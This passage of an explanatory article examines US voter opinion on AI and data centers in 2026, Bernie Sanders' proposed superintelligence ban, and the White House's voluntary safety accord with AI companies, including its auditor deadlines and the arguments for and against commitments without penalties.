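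Where voters could decide on data centers directly, though, the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, Mills reported. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped their construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review data centers and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican voters in the places that passed restrictions.

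These contests are strong evidence that people will vote against data centers near their homes, but weak evidence of what voters want from national AI policy. Data centers were probably already controversial in these towns, and voters had local reasons to object, including electricity bills and water use. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned against treating local opposition as a national mandate, since some areas want the economic development.

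Buchanan also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Regulating AI companies could therefore be popular even though few people based their vote on it.

Congress can have good reason to regulate AI even if the issue decides few votes. It regulates many things, such as aircraft maintenance, that almost nobody considers when voting. 商傳媒 reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about AI's dangers, said AI was not most Americans' main concern and should not be. But when an issue decides few votes, lawmakers have little reason to defy their party leaders or well-funded opponents. One network of political groups, Leading the Future, had about $100 million in backing from technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder when it launched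 in 2025, and it supported candidates from both parties.

On this evidence, members of Congress can fairly claim public support for stricter safety rules, but the poll doesn't show that voters have authorized a particular bill or that the midterm results reflected voters' views on AI.

### What Sanders and Bannon asked for

Lange named two prominent supporters of federal action: Bernie Sanders, a progressive senator who usually votes with the Democrats, and Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally on the right. Their agreement shows that concern about AI crosses political lines, but "federal action" can mean anything from a reporting requirement to a ban.

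In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw both AI that exceeds human intelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that the bill would also cover existing systems.

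The September poll offers little support for a bill this broad, because people who want federal safety standards or a slowdown don't necessarily want a pause or a ban. The ban on superintelligence may be more popular than the rest of the bill. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But voters who oppose a technology may not support a criminal law against it, and Quinnipiac found only 30% in favor of stopping development until companies could evaluate its safety.

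The bill had little chance of passing quickly. The Republican-controlled House was in recess until November, and Congress had passed no law regulating AI by the time the October poll came out. In November, Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported. That ban would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

Sanders was still asking for a pause and a ban in early December, when he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Congress appears to have passed no AI safety statute by then. Bills lapse if they do not become law before the new Congress meets in January, so supporters would have to reintroduce them.

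### The White House accord

The administration chose voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September, a week after Reuters published the poll, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to follow safety principles that included independent audits, but the agreement specified no consequences for breaking them, according to 商傳媒. Trump said the companies had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, ABC News reported.

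An executive order that Trump signed on the same day as the accord told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord concerns AI in general despite its name. Sanders' bill, by contrast, uses "superintelligence" in the usual sense, for AI more capable than people.

The commitments were given deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

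On that schedule, the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors could use that month to learn how each company works. But until the standards exist, they will have no common test, so one might accept a safeguard that another would reject.

### The case for voluntary commitments

The administration's main argument is economic. According to 商傳媒, a White House official said the administration's priority was a booming economy, with more opportunities for workers and less disruption from short-term changes. Trump also considers AI and data centers essential to keeping the US competitive, and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

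The accord's speed is a better argument for it than Trump's remark about guardrails. The companies signed it 17 days after their leaders had endorsed a slower pace, while Congress had passed nothing. The companies and the White House can also replace a useless or needlessly expensive voluntary standard without a vote in Congress, which matters because AI models can change a great deal in a few months.

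Critics object that a commitment without a penalty is least likely to hold when it matters most. Suppose an auditor finds a serious flaw just before a company plans to release a model ahead of its rivals. Delaying the release could cost the company a lot of money, but the accord states no penalty for going ahead. Under a binding law, a regulator could fine the company or block the release.

Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, doubted that some industry leaders wanted real limits. He summarized their message to Washington as "You can regulate us" but "don't really", Mills reported. Penniman wanted product liability rules and a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them. Persily thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for a threat to human survival. He suggested testing before release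 and incident reporting.

The companies do face some pressure to keep their promises. An auditor's criticism could embarrass them if it became public, and California's suit against OpenAI shows that a state can seek penalties under existing law. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and neither kind of pressure gives an auditor the power to stop a dangerous release.

In the October poll, conducted just after the accord was signed, 57% of registered voters still thought the administration took AI risks too lightly, although some may not have heard about the accord. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes.

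Those November figures may reflect opinion of Trump more than of the accord. In August, registered voters disapproved of his handling of the economy by about the same ratio, 66% to 29%. A pollster could measure opinion of the accord itself by describing its terms and asking whether people preferred it to a law with penalties.

Whether the accord gives most of the September respondents what they wanted depends largely on who writes the standards due in January. If federal officials write them, the government will have played a major role in setting safety standards, even without the power to enforce them. Standards written by the companies would be closer to the self-regulation that many respondents lacked confidence in.
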